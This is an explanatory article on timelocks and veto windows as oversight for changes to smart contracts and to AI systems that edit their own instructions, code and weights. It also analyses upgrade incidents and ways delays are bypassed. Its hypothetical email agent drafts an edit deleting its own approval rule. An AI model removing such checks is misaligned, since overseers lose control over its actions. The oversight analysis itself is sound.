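# Timelocks and veto windows as oversight for changes to autonomous systems

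## What are timelocks and veto windows, and how do AI systems change themselves?

A timelock is a rule, often enforced by software, that an announced change to a system cannot take effect until a set time has passed. A veto window is the period between when a change is announced and when it takes effect, during which a named party may stop it. Developers have used both mostly for blockchain programs that hold other people's money, and parliaments and drug regulators have similar arrangements. Whether they would work for AI is now a practical question, because AI systems edit their own instructions, code and numerical parameters, and help build the models that replace them.

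Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model with tools and a memory, manages someone's email by following a file of standing instructions. One line in the file requires the agent to ask the owner before it writes to a new address, and the agent drafts an edit that would delete that line. Under a seven-day timelock, the software sends the owner the old and new wording and keeps the old wording in force for the week. If the owner objects during that time, the software cancels the edit. Otherwise, it deletes the line on the eighth day.

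Parts of this invented case exist in real software. OpenClaw is a free AI agent program that people use through messaging apps, and it keeps each agent's persona and limits in a file named SOUL.md. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw gives the model this file and several others on every turn, so an edit can change behavior almost at once. In OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the developers invite the agent to revise the file and tell it, "If you change this file, tell the user", but this instruction includes no delay or veto.

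With Implexa's add-on *EvoClaw*, the agent proposes such edits, and a setting that its manual forbids it to change determines which proposals need approval. At the "supervised" level, a human must approve every proposal. At the "autonomous" level, the default, proposals apply automatically and the human is notified. A level in between applies edits to some sections of the file and holds the rest for approval. None of the three is a veto window, because the owner either has to decide on an edit before it applies or learns about it afterward.

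### The parts of the arrangement

The seven-day rule in the email case combines a fixed delay, an announcement of what will change and when, a veto (the power to stop the change), and exit (the ability to leave before the change takes effect). The time available for leaving is the exit window. An emergency bypass, which the email case lacks, is the power to make a change without the normal delay. Each of these can exist without the others.

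If a company holds a finished update for a week without telling anyone, outsiders can't use the delay. OpenZeppelin, which publishes building blocks for blockchain programs, recommends delays in its *Timelock Controller* because they let users leave if they disagree with a decision. Leaving does not stop the change, however. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock*, a related package, has a role for cancelling operations that is separate from proposing and executing them. Users can also have a right to exit without a delay or veto. The Ethereum project's page *What is a DAO?* describes investment clubs and similar groups, run through blockchain programs, whose members can leave at any time with their share of the common treasury.

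In British law, Parliament can annul some rules after they have taken effect. Ministers make detailed rules, known as statutory instruments, under powers that Acts of Parliament give them. Under the negative procedure, either House can annul an instrument, usually within 40 days, as UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* explains. The delay before an instrument takes effect can be shorter and rests on convention. UK Parliament's *What happens to statutory instruments under the negative procedure* gives it as at least 21 days after the government presents the instrument. Strictly, the veto window closes when the rule takes effect, and Parliament then has only a power to undo it. If an agent has already spent two weeks acting on new instructions, a power to undo the change is much weaker than a veto.

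A bypass can skip prior approval rather than a delay. Erskine May, the standard guide to procedure at Westminster, describes "made affirmative" instruments, which take effect immediately but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a period that the parent Act sets.

Veto windows are most easily confused with prior approval, under which nothing happens until someone agrees. Under a veto window, the change proceeds unless someone stops it. The UK Parliament uses both procedures. A draft affirmative instrument cannot come into effect without approval, however long that takes, while a negative instrument comes into effect without further action if nobody objects. According to the Institute for Government, around 75% of such legislation follows the negative procedure. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2004), set four tracks for changes to drug manufacturing. Some changes need approval before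 the product is distributed, while others need a submission at least 30 days before distribution, a submission at the time of distribution, or only a description in an annual report. The rule text in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, reserves the 30-day track for "moderate changes". It also lets a company request faster review of a change that needs approval, either for public health reasons or because delay would cause extraordinary hardship.

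If a reviewer is ill or busy with other work, prior approval blocks every change, while a veto window lets every change through. The House of Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979. That may be because ministers avoid making rules that would provoke an objection. But according to the parliamentary guide, a backbencher's motion to annul is unlikely to be debated without wide support, so a member can have the right to object but no realistic way to use it.

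### Smart contracts and the demand for upgrades

Blockchain developers came to timelocks after starting with programs that could not change. A smart contract is a program that runs as written on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) and can hold money. On Ethereum, a major blockchain for these programs, nobody can alter a contract's code after launch, including its author. This was attractive because someone who had read the code knew what it could do with the money. But it can also leave developers unable to fix a known flaw, as the Ethereum project's guide *Upgrading smart contracts* points out.

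One remedy is migration. The developer writes a new contract, copies every balance across, updates whatever else relied on the old address and persuades everyone to move. An upgradeable proxy avoids most of this work. Users call a contract named the proxy, which stores the data and the address of a second contract containing the logic, and forwards each call there. To upgrade, the developer launches a new logic contract and replaces the stored address. Neither original contract's code has changed, as OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern* stresses, but calls to the proxy now run the new logic.

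*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) examined more than 44 million Ethereum contracts. About 3% were upgradeable, and developers had upgraded only 0.34% of those. These small shares are weak evidence about the contracts that matter, because most contracts are idle. About 90% had recorded a single transaction, typically the one that created them.

With a proxy, whoever can replace the stored address can change the contract's rules while it holds users' money, which fixed code prevented. A timelock is a compromise that allows upgrades but delays them, so users can see a change coming and withdraw their money first. The same delay applies to urgent repairs.

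Consensys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) rejects this bargain and argues for narrower powers, such as letting the owner raise a payout multiplier but never lower it. It also mentions proxies that move users to new code only when they opt in, which amounts to prior approval by each user.

Someone still has to hold the power to upgrade. That may be a single developer, a few people who must sign together, or a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that governs smart contracts, usually by votes weighted by the tokens each member holds. The contract carries out the result of a vote without an official's involvement. Large sums can depend on these votes. One such organization, called The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016, according to IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. Some DAOs let people block a result. In Nouns, for example, a majority vote with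 a quorum takes effect automatically unless the founders veto it.

### Four kinds of change to an AI system

By contrast, no part of an AI system is immutable, and whoever controls its files can replace them. The system itself may now write the replacement, which can be new program code, weights or configuration, or a successor system.

Program code here means the ordinary software around a language model, which gives it tools and manages its work. A coding agent can edit software, including its own. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this repeatedly. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the system tests each rewrite instead. It starts with one agent, which reads the logs of its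 own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks later parents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.

Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which spans several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the loop that chose parents and kept the archive.

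Work since then has loosened some of those limits. A 2026 system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying the agent editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent edit itself using comparisons across tasks and related versions, where earlier systems used one agent's attempt at one task. Other systems test changes more strictly. AIDE² keeps a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while it is running, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports. That makes any timelock difficult to apply, and a seven-day wait on each change would rule the design out.

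Weights are the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, that training sets and that turn its input into output. SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, presented, lets a model write the material for its own further training. Given a passage of text, the model produces a "self-edit" (SE), for instance a list of things the passage implies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a standard training method, then turns the old weights θ into new ones:

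θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce the kinds of self-edit that improved the answers. Accuracy on such questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. In a second experiment, the model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without the reinforcement learning. However, the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked as solvable.

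In SEAL, a training algorithm changes the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had an open model with 27 billion parameters write new values for its weights directly. The model had access to its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a programming session that blocked every form of training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

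In the sessions behind that result, the surrounding software tested the model's edit once on problems the model could not read, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. A smaller model from the same family, working without that test, submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The model doing the editing keeps its old weights during a session, so submission is a natural place to put a delay. In this experiment, no person took part in the decision to submit. The sessions that gave the largest gains took a few hours each on a single graphics processor, so a week's delay would last far longer than the editing.

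Configuration means the instructions, memory files, tools, permissions and settings that shape an AI system's behavior, as distinct from its weights and program code. OpenClaw's SOUL.md, which the agent edits itself, is an example. Configuration and code overlap, since a tool that an agent writes for itself is also a program.

Configuration changes are quick and easy to make, and people can read them. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rates an agent's self-description as highly observable because a person can compare versions, approve an edit or restore the old text. Tallam rates the observability of weights as "very low", so people have to rely on saved copies, tests of behavior and outside gates. These ratings are Tallam's judgment, not measurements. Even a readable edit may leave traces in the agent's memory after someone reverses it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)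 recommends prior approval for skills, the reusable procedures that some agents write for themselves. A skill that passes its tests waits in a staging library until a human reviewer promotes it. For weights, the guide advises that production systems rule out self-modification for now.

Building a successor is a different sort of change because the system doing the work stays the same and a new one replaces it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In one research project, Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23%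 in a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic says AI systems cannot yet design their own successors unaided.

An AI system changes through many code edits and experiments, then training, then the release of a model that people start to use, so there is no single change to post for seven days. The 2026 proposals would put the waiting period at one point in this process, before a new model begins to help build the next.

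A timelock could be added to each of these processes, but a delay alone doesn't let anyone stop a change. In the email case, the owner can stop the edit only if the notice shows what will actually change and a week is long enough to work out the consequences. The owner's objection must also block the edit, and the agent must have no other way to get the same result, such as writing a note in its memory file.

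## How does a timelock on an upgrade work?

A common way to delay upgrades on Ethereum is to make a timelock contract the owner of a proxy contract. The proxy accepts upgrades only from its owner, so the developers can't replace the code themselves. They have to schedule the replacement with the timelock and wait.

OpenZeppelin added a contract of this kind, the TimelockController, to its library in November 2020. Nine months later the company counted 316 copies on five blockchains, according to its *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem*. The delay gives users time to leave, and it also lets the team notice if someone has taken over an administrator's account.

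### One upgrade, step by step

Suppose a lending program keeps its deposits behind a proxy, and its developers want to change how it calculates interest. A TimelockController with a minimum delay of seven days owns the proxy. The developers share a multisig, a wallet whose transactions require several people's signatures.

The developers first deploy the new logic contract at its own address. Anyone can now inspect the new code, but nothing changes for users yet because the proxy still forwards their calls to the old address.

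The multisig then calls the timelock's "schedule" function and describes the change exactly. OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the reference for the contract, lists the fields. The target is the contract to call, here the proxy. The value is any money to send with the call, usually zero. The data field holds the function to run and its inputs, in this case an instruction to switch to the new address. There can also be a predecessor, meaning another change that has to happen first, and a salt, an arbitrary number that tells two otherwise identical changes apart. The timelock combines these fields into one identifier:

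id = H(target, value, data, predecessor, salt)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. The multisig also chooses a delay D, which must be at least the minimum. If D is long enough and the identifier is new, the timelock stores the identifier with the time at which the change becomes ready:

ready time = time of scheduling + D

The timelock also writes the target, value, data, predecessor and delay to the blockchain's public log in an entry named CallScheduled, which serves as the announcement. It records a nonzero salt in a separate entry.

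The old code keeps running for the next seven days. In the email case, the software deleted the line automatically on the eighth day, but a smart contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction. An executor therefore has to call "execute" and supply the same fields again. The timelock hashes them, looks up the result, checks that the ready time has passed and calls the proxy, which switches to the new logic. If the executor supplies a different address, the hash doesn't match and the timelock rejects the call. Once the call succeeds, the timelock marks the identifier as done, and nobody can use it again.

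The hash fixes the address of the new code. On Ethereum that normally fixes the code too, since nobody can alter a contract after launch. But the new logic contract could itself be a proxy, and then its owner could point it to different code after reviewers had approved it. An announcement that identified an AI model only by its file name would have the same weakness, which a hash of the weights file would avoid.

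A canceller can call "cancel" with the identifier at any point before execution, even after the delay has ended, and the timelock deletes the record. This doesn't block the change permanently, because the proposer can schedule it again and restart the delay, so the canceller has to keep watching if the proposer persists. An executor may act as soon as the delay ends, so the canceller can count only on the delay itself.

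### What each role can do alone

OpenZeppelin separates four roles, and one account can hold several of them.

| Role | What a holder can do alone | What a holder can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Schedule any change | Bring it into effect before the minimum delay has passed |
| Canceller | Remove any scheduled change that nobody has executed | Schedule or execute a change |
| Executor | Carry out a scheduled change once it is ready | Choose the change or alter it |
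| Admin | Appoint and dismiss holders of the other roles | Change the delay directly |

The limit on executors failed once, through a flaw that OpenZeppelin fixed in August 2021.

A team can open the executor role to everyone. *Govern with Timelocks*, a guide from Hyperlane, a project that connects blockchains, recommends this so that a valid change can't stall while its proposer is offline. But a thief who takes over the proposer's account can then schedule a malicious upgrade, wait out the delay and execute it alone, unless a canceller steps in. By default, the timelock also gives its initial proposers the canceller role, so if the team appoints no other canceller, only the stolen account can cancel the upgrade.

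A proposer who can cancel changes can also block their own removal, because the change that would remove them has to wait like any other. OpenZeppelin calls this standoff a "proposer fight". Maple's *Governor Timelock* describes a design that prevents it by not letting cancellers remove scheduled changes to roles, but this also stops them from removing a thief's changes to roles.

By default the timelock is its own admin, so new appointments and changes to the delay must also go through the delay. A team may appoint a second admin for the initial setup, and that admin can change roles without delay. It couldn't upgrade the proxy immediately, but it could remove every canceller in a single transaction, leaving nobody able to cancel an upgrade. OpenZeppelin advises the second admin to give up the role once setup is complete.

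A cancellation also has to reach the timelock. Many projects put a voting contract in front of it, and each contract keeps its own record of a proposal. CodeHawks' *Unsynchronized cancel functions in the Governance and TimelockController contracts* (2025) reports that in one project, cancelling a proposal changed only the voting contract's record. If the proposal was already in the timelock's queue, an executor could still run it, even though the voting contract showed it as cancelled.

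### Compound's timelock

Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, adopted a timelock before OpenZeppelin's existed. Its administrators could previously change the rules instantly, but now every administrative call had to wait in a public queue for at least two days. OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the new code, described the switch as one from "instant, forced" upgrades to "time-delayed, opt-out" ones. The patch was also meant to keep the functions for withdrawing deposits and repaying loans available throughout, because the notice would be useless to users who couldn't get their money out.

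Voting by token holders later replaced the administrators. Under Compound's documented rules, a proposal waits two days for review, goes to a three-day vote and, if it passes, waits two more days in the timelock, so any change takes at least a week. Anyone may queue a successful proposal, and anyone may execute it once the timelock delay ends.

Compound's queue works much like OpenZeppelin's. *Compound V2*, a walk-through of the code, shows that the delay can be 2 to 30 days and that the hash covers the planned execution time as well as the details of the call. The main difference is that a change expires for good if no one executes it within 14 days after it becomes ready.

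Changes scheduled through the TimelockController on Ethereum never expire. Once its delay has passed, a change stays ready until someone executes or cancels it. Users might judge a change harmless in March and forget it, and an executor could then run it in December, when the program holds ten times as much money and other parts of it have changed. OpenZeppelin's later timelock for Sui, another blockchain, includes an expiry period. The example in its documentation sets a 24-hour delay, followed by seven days to execute the change.

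Compound's rules for cancelling a proposal are narrow. Proposers can withdraw their own proposals any time before execution. Others can cancel one only if the votes delegated to its proposer have fallen below the minimum needed to make a proposal, 25,000 in Compound's documentation. The first version of the voting system also had a temporary guardian, a privileged account that could cancel any unexecuted proposal (OpenZeppelin, 2020). Without a guardian, opponents who have lost a vote usually can't stop the change during the last two days, but they can use this exit window to withdraw their money.

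### Putting the delay inside the proxy

With both of these designs, a user has to check who owns the proxy to find out whether upgrades are delayed. *ERC-3561* (Porter, 2021) proposed building the delay into the proxy itself. Porter wanted to help anonymous developers, who struggle to persuade strangers that they won't swap in malicious code. The Ethereum project's standards site now marks the proposal as stagnant.

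Porter's proxy stores a second address, for the next logic contract, and the number of the first block at which the administrator may switch to it. (A blockchain adds transactions in numbered blocks, so block numbers can serve as a clock.) The administrator names the new contract, waits and then calls "upgrade". The wait starts at zero, so the proxy works like an ordinary one until the administrator sets a delay. The administrator can lengthen the wait but not shorten it. The administrator can also forbid new proposals until some future block, or forever, which makes the code unchangeable. Porter advises users to check that the wait is at least two weeks if the developers usually reveal upgrades beforehand, and at least a month in most other cases.

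Porter's design gives users time to leave before an upgrade, but only the administrator can cancel it. Users also see less in advance than they can with OpenZeppelin's TimelockController. A new logic contract often needs a setup call when it takes over, such as one that records who is in charge. In OpenZeppelin's design, that call can be part of the scheduled data, so the hash covers it. In Porter's design, the administrator supplies the setup data only at the time of the upgrade, so users who spent a month studying the new code may never have seen its initial values.

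Another gap in the example code is that it installs new logic immediately whenever the current address is zero. This makes sense for the first installation, but the code doesn't stop the administrator from proposing the zero address as an upgrade. After waiting out the delay on that proposal, the administrator could install any code immediately.

A delay between upgrades limits how often the code can change, but it doesn't guarantee notice of a change. OWASP's *SCWE-005*, an entry in a software-security organization's list of smart contract weaknesses, recommends a timelock on upgrades and includes a sample contract with a one-day delay. The sample counts that day from the previous upgrade, so if the last upgrade was a month ago, the owner can replace the code immediately without announcing anything.

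### How long does the delay have to be?

The clock starts when the proposer announces the change. Before it runs out, someone has to notice the announcement, understand what the change would do, decide to object and get the objection into the timelock. The window is useful only if

D > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to block

For a user who wants to leave, the last term is the time it takes to withdraw.

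Noticing a scheduled change takes some effort because few people read the log that contains the CallScheduled entry. Lido's *Timelock Governance* describes a command-line tool that searches recent blocks for these entries and decodes each into a function and its inputs. By default it searches the last 5,000 blocks, or about 17 hours on Ethereum, so someone who ran it every two days at that setting would miss most of the blocks in between. Automatic alerts are faster. *ERC-8306*, a draft standard that would attach a delay to each privileged role, relies on monitoring systems to detect suspicious scheduling during the delay.

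Understanding an upgrade usually takes longer than decoding its entry, which may show only the address the proxy will switch to. Somebody then has to read the code there. Voting on a Compound proposal used to open one block after submission and last 2.63 days, so with the two-day timelock a change could take effect in under five days. Because people had repeatedly asked for time to audit new contracts, a proposal recorded by Tally (2021) added two days before the vote and lengthened the vote to three days. The timelock's delay stayed the same. Adding review time before the timelock works as long as the code can't change between the first announcement and the end of the delay.

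How quickly an upgrade can be blocked depends on who holds the power to cancel it. If that power belongs to a multisig, enough of its members have to be awake, agree to cancel, and sign. Hyperlane advises giving the role to parties that can respond quickly.

Nobody knows in advance how long any of this will take, so it helps to think in probabilities. Put noticing and understanding together as the time it takes to find the fault, and deciding and blocking together as b. If the delay is D, the fault has to come to light within the first D − b days. Let F(t) be the probability that someone finds it within t days, and let q be the probability that, once someone has found it, a person with the authority to cancel does so. Then

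chance of stopping a bad change = q × F(D − b)

If D is no longer than b, the chance is zero. Suppose, for example, that the time to find a fault follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 days, so F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/5). Reviewers who haven't yet found the fault are then as likely to find it on one day as on any other. Suppose also that b is 1 day and q is 0.8.

| Delay | Days left to find the fault | Chance of finding it in time | Chance of stopping the change |
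|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 | 18.1% | 15% |
| 7 days | 6 | 69.9% | 56% |
| 14 days | 13 | 92.6% | 74% |
| 30 days | 29 | 99.7% | 80% |

The inputs are invented, so the percentages don't describe any real system, but the delays are realistic. Compound's delay is two days, and its timelock allows at most 30. Braintrust, a hiring network with its own token, gives at least 7 days' notice of changes and says major upgrades may get 14.

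Lengthening the delay from 2 days to 7 nearly quadruples the chance of stopping the change, while going from 14 to 30 adds only six percentage points. No delay can raise that chance above q, which is 0.8 here because the people with authority don't act in one case out of five, perhaps because they have lost a key, trust the proposer or are the proposer. With a seven-day delay, raising q to 0.95 would increase the chance from 56% to 66%. Halving the average time to find a fault would instead increase it to 73%, almost as much as doubling the delay. Better monitoring and clearer announcements can therefore replace much of the delay, which matters because a longer delay also holds up urgent repairs.

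Hyperlane recommends a minimum of one day for systems in use. With these inputs, that leaves no chance of blocking a change in time, because deciding and blocking take up the whole day. If the canceller could act within two hours, the chance would be about 13%. That estimate is probably too low for a crude attack, such as a transfer of ownership to an unknown address, which an automatic alert could flag in minutes, but it may be too high for a subtle error in new code.

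The exponential curve also assumes that reviewers would eventually find every fault. If they could never find 30% of faults, F would level off at 0.7 and even an endless delay would stop only 56% of bad changes. The formula also leaves out attempts to evade review. A proposer who wants a bad change to get through can schedule it just before a holiday or hide it among 20 harmless ones.

Element, another blockchain finance project, lets an authorized party extend its timelock's wait once. If a reviewer becomes suspicious on the sixth day of seven, that party can extend the wait so that the reviewer has time to finish. D in the formula therefore grows only for changes that look doubtful, and routine upgrades proceed at the normal speed.

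### What a timelock doesn't check

A timelock checks who is calling, whether the hash matches and whether enough time has passed, but not whether the change is good. If a proposer schedules a theft and nobody cancels it, the timelock will let an executor carry it out once the delay has passed.

A timelock delays only the calls that have to pass through it. When Compound adopted its timelock, it deliberately exempted one role, which could pause some functions immediately. Other gaps are accidental. On Sui, a program that uses the simpler functions of OpenZeppelin's package has to check for itself that an approval came from its own timelock. If the developers forget this check, the program will accept approvals from someone else's timelock, and the documentation warns that the omission "silently disables the delay".

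A system's behavior can change without an upgrade. A lending program that takes its prices from an outside source will treat borrowers differently if that source changes, even though its own code is the same. The effect of a scheduled change can also shift while it waits. OpenZeppelin warns that other proposals or third parties may alter balances and permissions before the change runs. Reviewers could approve two changes that are each harmless alone and miss what they do together.

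An AI agent depends on more outside inputs than a lending program does. Suppose only the timelock software can write to the email agent's file of standing instructions. The agent's behavior still depends on its memory, the messages and web pages it reads, and the language model behind it, which the model's provider may replace overnight. The timelock would not delay changes to any of these.

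## What happened when upgradeable smart contracts relied on delays?

Smart contracts have used delays for years, in public and with users' money at stake. Researchers have counted millions of proxies and upgrades, but three of the largest studies did not count delays. Most evidence on how well delays work therefore comes from individual incidents.

### How often do developers upgrade?

Qasse and colleagues surveyed 44 million Ethereum contracts and found that about 3% were upgradeable. They looked for the code patterns of seven proxy standards, then searched the blockchain's log for nine kinds of entry that proxies write when they switch to new code. They found 4,397 upgraded contracts among the 1.3 million upgradeable ones. Most of the upgraded contracts had few versions, though one had gone through 70.

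Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, identified proxies by their behavior instead. They examined all 50.8 million contracts launched on Ethereum up to September 2022 and counted a contract as a proxy if it forwarded calls to another contract with the same interface. By that test, 14.2% were active proxies. In a sample of proxies that the researchers classified by hand, 32.2% allowed upgrades, while the other 67.8% forwarded calls to a fixed address. A fixed proxy can still be useful, for instance as a cheap way to launch many copies of the same program.

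In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tracked the stored addresses to which contracts forward their calls on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain. They counted each change of address as an upgrade, even if the contract followed no standard and logged nothing. They also checked 1,660 of these forwarding contracts, called proxies, from an earlier research dataset, and 1,523 had never been upgraded.

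| Study | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Qasse and colleagues | 44 million Ethereum contracts, by code patterns and log entries | 3% upgradeable; developers had upgraded 0.34% of those |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 50.8 million Ethereum contracts, by how they passed on calls | 14.2% active proxies; 32.2% of a sample upgradeable |
| Wang and colleagues | Two blockchains, by changes to the stored address | 830,387 upgradeable contracts; developers had upgraded about 10% |

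The gap between 0.34% and 10% comes partly from the methods. Wang and colleagues kept only contracts that had forwarded calls to more than one address, which raised their share by excluding proxies that had always used the same code. The log search probably understates the share. It found no upgrades for one common type of proxy, in which the logic contract holds the upgrade function, while Wang and colleagues found upgrades in 51 of the 55 proxies of this type that they identified on Ethereum. The 1,660 older proxies suggest a share of about 8%, but that sample is small.

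Qasse and colleagues also compared old and new versions of contracts where the code was public. About 32% of the changes they classified added or removed features, and about 23% fixed a vulnerability. The second figure is rough because they counted a fix whenever automated tools flagged a flaw in the old version but not in the new one. Still, it suggests that fixes make up a fair share of the changes a timelock would delay.

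### Who controls the upgrades, and how many have to wait?

None of the three studies measured what share of upgrades had to pass through a timelock. OpenZeppelin counted 316 copies of its timelock in 2021, but that count doesn't reveal the share, since one timelock can own many proxies. Ebrahimi and colleagues leave for future research whether a vote, a multisig or a single account controls upgrades, and whether the arrangement suits the number of users.

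The figures are better for groups that decide by vote. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 DAOs, most of which let token holders assign their votes to delegates. In the 52 with data on delegates, the largest delegate held a median of about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98%. In roughly two-thirds of the 38 DAOs with usable quorum figures, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, but could still lose if enough others voted against the proposal. Where so few people decide, the delay after a vote may be the first time anyone else has a reason to look at the change.

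Anyone who does look may have trouble seeing what changed. Most people look up contracts on block explorers, websites that display what is on a blockchain. According to Wang and colleagues, the main explorers failed to recognize 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts, or about 77%. In another 319 cases, the explorer displayed the wrong logic contract because the proxy stored one address where explorers look but ran the code at another. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked 307 applications that used proxies and found that the developers of 297 had not published the address of at least one logic contract.

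### Thirty-seven upgrades that went wrong

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents that involved upgradeable contracts, from four public databases. They sorted them by cause.

| What went wrong | Incidents | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone skipped or mishandled a setup step | 4 | Ronin Bridge, 2024: a new variable stayed at zero and disabled a security check; $12 million |
| Old and new code clashed | 7 | EFVault, 2023: the new version misread a number that the old one had stored; $5.1 million |
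| The new code contained a mistake | 12 | SafeMoon, 2023: a stray "!" reversed a permission check; $8 million |
| The new code was malicious | 14 | Radiant, 2024: thieves had stolen several signing keys; $58 million |

A delay can help most against malicious code. Most of those 14 upgrades followed the theft of private keys, and the inserted code was usually short. It checked that the caller was the thief, then transferred whatever the contract held. A reviewer could spot that quickly, and the real owners would know they hadn't scheduled the upgrade. These incidents cost about $115 million.

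But ordinary upgrades can contain similar code. Wang and colleagues searched their collection for it and flagged 3,065 upgrades that let the owner or another chosen account move assets at will. They note that such code may have a legitimate purpose. A canceller who blocked every match would stop many harmless changes, so someone still has to judge each match.

In most of the other 23 incidents, developers had made a mistake and missed it in their own checks. A delay gives outsiders a chance to find such mistakes, but reading the new code may not be enough. The new EFVault code was dangerous because it read a very large deposit limit, left in storage by the previous version, as a unit setting. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to compare the new code with the values already in the contract's storage.

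Wang and colleagues put the total at more than $400 million, but about $189 million of that comes from two incidents in 2017 at Parity, a maker of digital wallets, before Compound or OpenZeppelin had a timelock. Both incidents came from setup functions that strangers could call. The total also seems to include about $110 million that wasn't stolen but that users of Aave, a lending program, couldn't reach for a week in 2023. An upgrade had removed a function that other contracts relied on.

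OWASP's *Proxy & Upgradeability Vulnerabilities* (2026) overlaps heavily with the tenth category in the organization's 2026 list of smart contract risks. It recommends that developers announce upgrades, leave time for review, verify the new code and its storage layout, and test the upgrade in a simulation. The upgrade cases that OWASP describes for 2025 account for somewhat more than $10 million in losses. The figure of $905 million for 2025 that is sometimes quoted alongside the list covers smart contract incidents of every kind.

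### Tornado Cash: the vote approved an address

Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that pools deposits so that outsiders can't trace who withdrew what. Its token holders vote on proposals, each of which is a small contract. If a proposal passes, there is a fixed delay, and then the governance system runs whatever code is at the proposal's address, with full powers.

In May 2023 the voters approved a proposal whose author described it as reusing the logic of an earlier one. It also contained a function that let the author destroy the contract. After the vote, the author destroyed it, put different code at the same address and had the governance system run that code. The new code gave the author 1.2 million votes, more than the roughly 700,000 legitimate votes.

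The timelock worked as intended, delaying the change for the full waiting period. But the vote had approved an address, and on Ethereum at that time a contract's author could sometimes replace the code at an address by destroying the contract and deploying another in its place. Wang and colleagues mention this technique as a rare way to upgrade. Ethereum largely prevented this in March 2024, when it stopped deleting a contract's code unless the contract was destroyed in the same transaction that created it. The replacement would have failed if the governance system had recorded a hash of the code and checked the code against it just before running it.

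Anyone who read the code during the vote or the delay could have seen the self-destruct function and asked why a proposal would need it. Voters presumably trusted the description. In the last section's formula, the problem was the time to understand, and another week might not have helped people who thought they had already seen this code.

The author controlled the vote but could not take the money in the main deposit pools, because no vote could change their code. The author did take tokens that voters had locked in the governance system, then proposed to give up control, and the voters accepted.

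### Compound Proposal 289: two days to bargain

In July 2024 a group of Compound token holders called the Golden Boys, led by a large investor known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group ran. The proposal passed on July 28 by about 682,000 votes to 634,000. Critics called it an attack on the treasury, while its supporters said they had bought their tokens and won a vote.

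Here everyone understood the change, but its opponents had lost the vote, and Compound's rules gave them no veto as long as the proposer kept enough votes. The proposer could still withdraw the proposal, though, and the timelock left two days to negotiate. In that time Humpy agreed to withdraw it, and in return Compound's side agreed to put forward a plan to pay part of the program's reserves to people who locked up their tokens.

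So the delay helped stop a change that no one else had the right to cancel. It worked because the proposer was a known party who wanted something the other side could offer, whereas a thief with a stolen key has no reason to negotiate. But the group got a concession by winning a vote that many members considered illegitimate, and another group could try the same thing. Lido, a program for earning interest on ether, has since let its users lengthen its delay by locking up their tokens, which gives opponents some bargaining power.

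The exit window would have given token holders little protection in this case. Lenders could withdraw their money from Compound, but the proposal concerned the treasury, and token holders can't withdraw their share of that. They could only sell their tokens, probably at a lower price.

### Drift: no delay on the administrators

On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $295 million of users' money from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, without needing to upgrade any code. Drift initially blamed a "rapid takeover of Drift's Security Council administrative powers", as Garcia reported in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026).

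The council was a multisig with five members. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), any two members could authorize an administrative action, which took effect immediately. These actions included appointing a new administrator, accepting a new asset as collateral, changing the price source and raising withdrawal limits. Whoever became administrator could therefore remove every rule that protected the deposits. The thieves did this and made their withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

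Two members had unknowingly approved the takeover by signing misleading requests. An approval on Solana normally expires within a minute or two, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone cancels it. The thieves apparently had the signatures they needed by March 30, at least a day before the takeover. But nobody announced what the two members had signed, so only the thieves could make use of that time.

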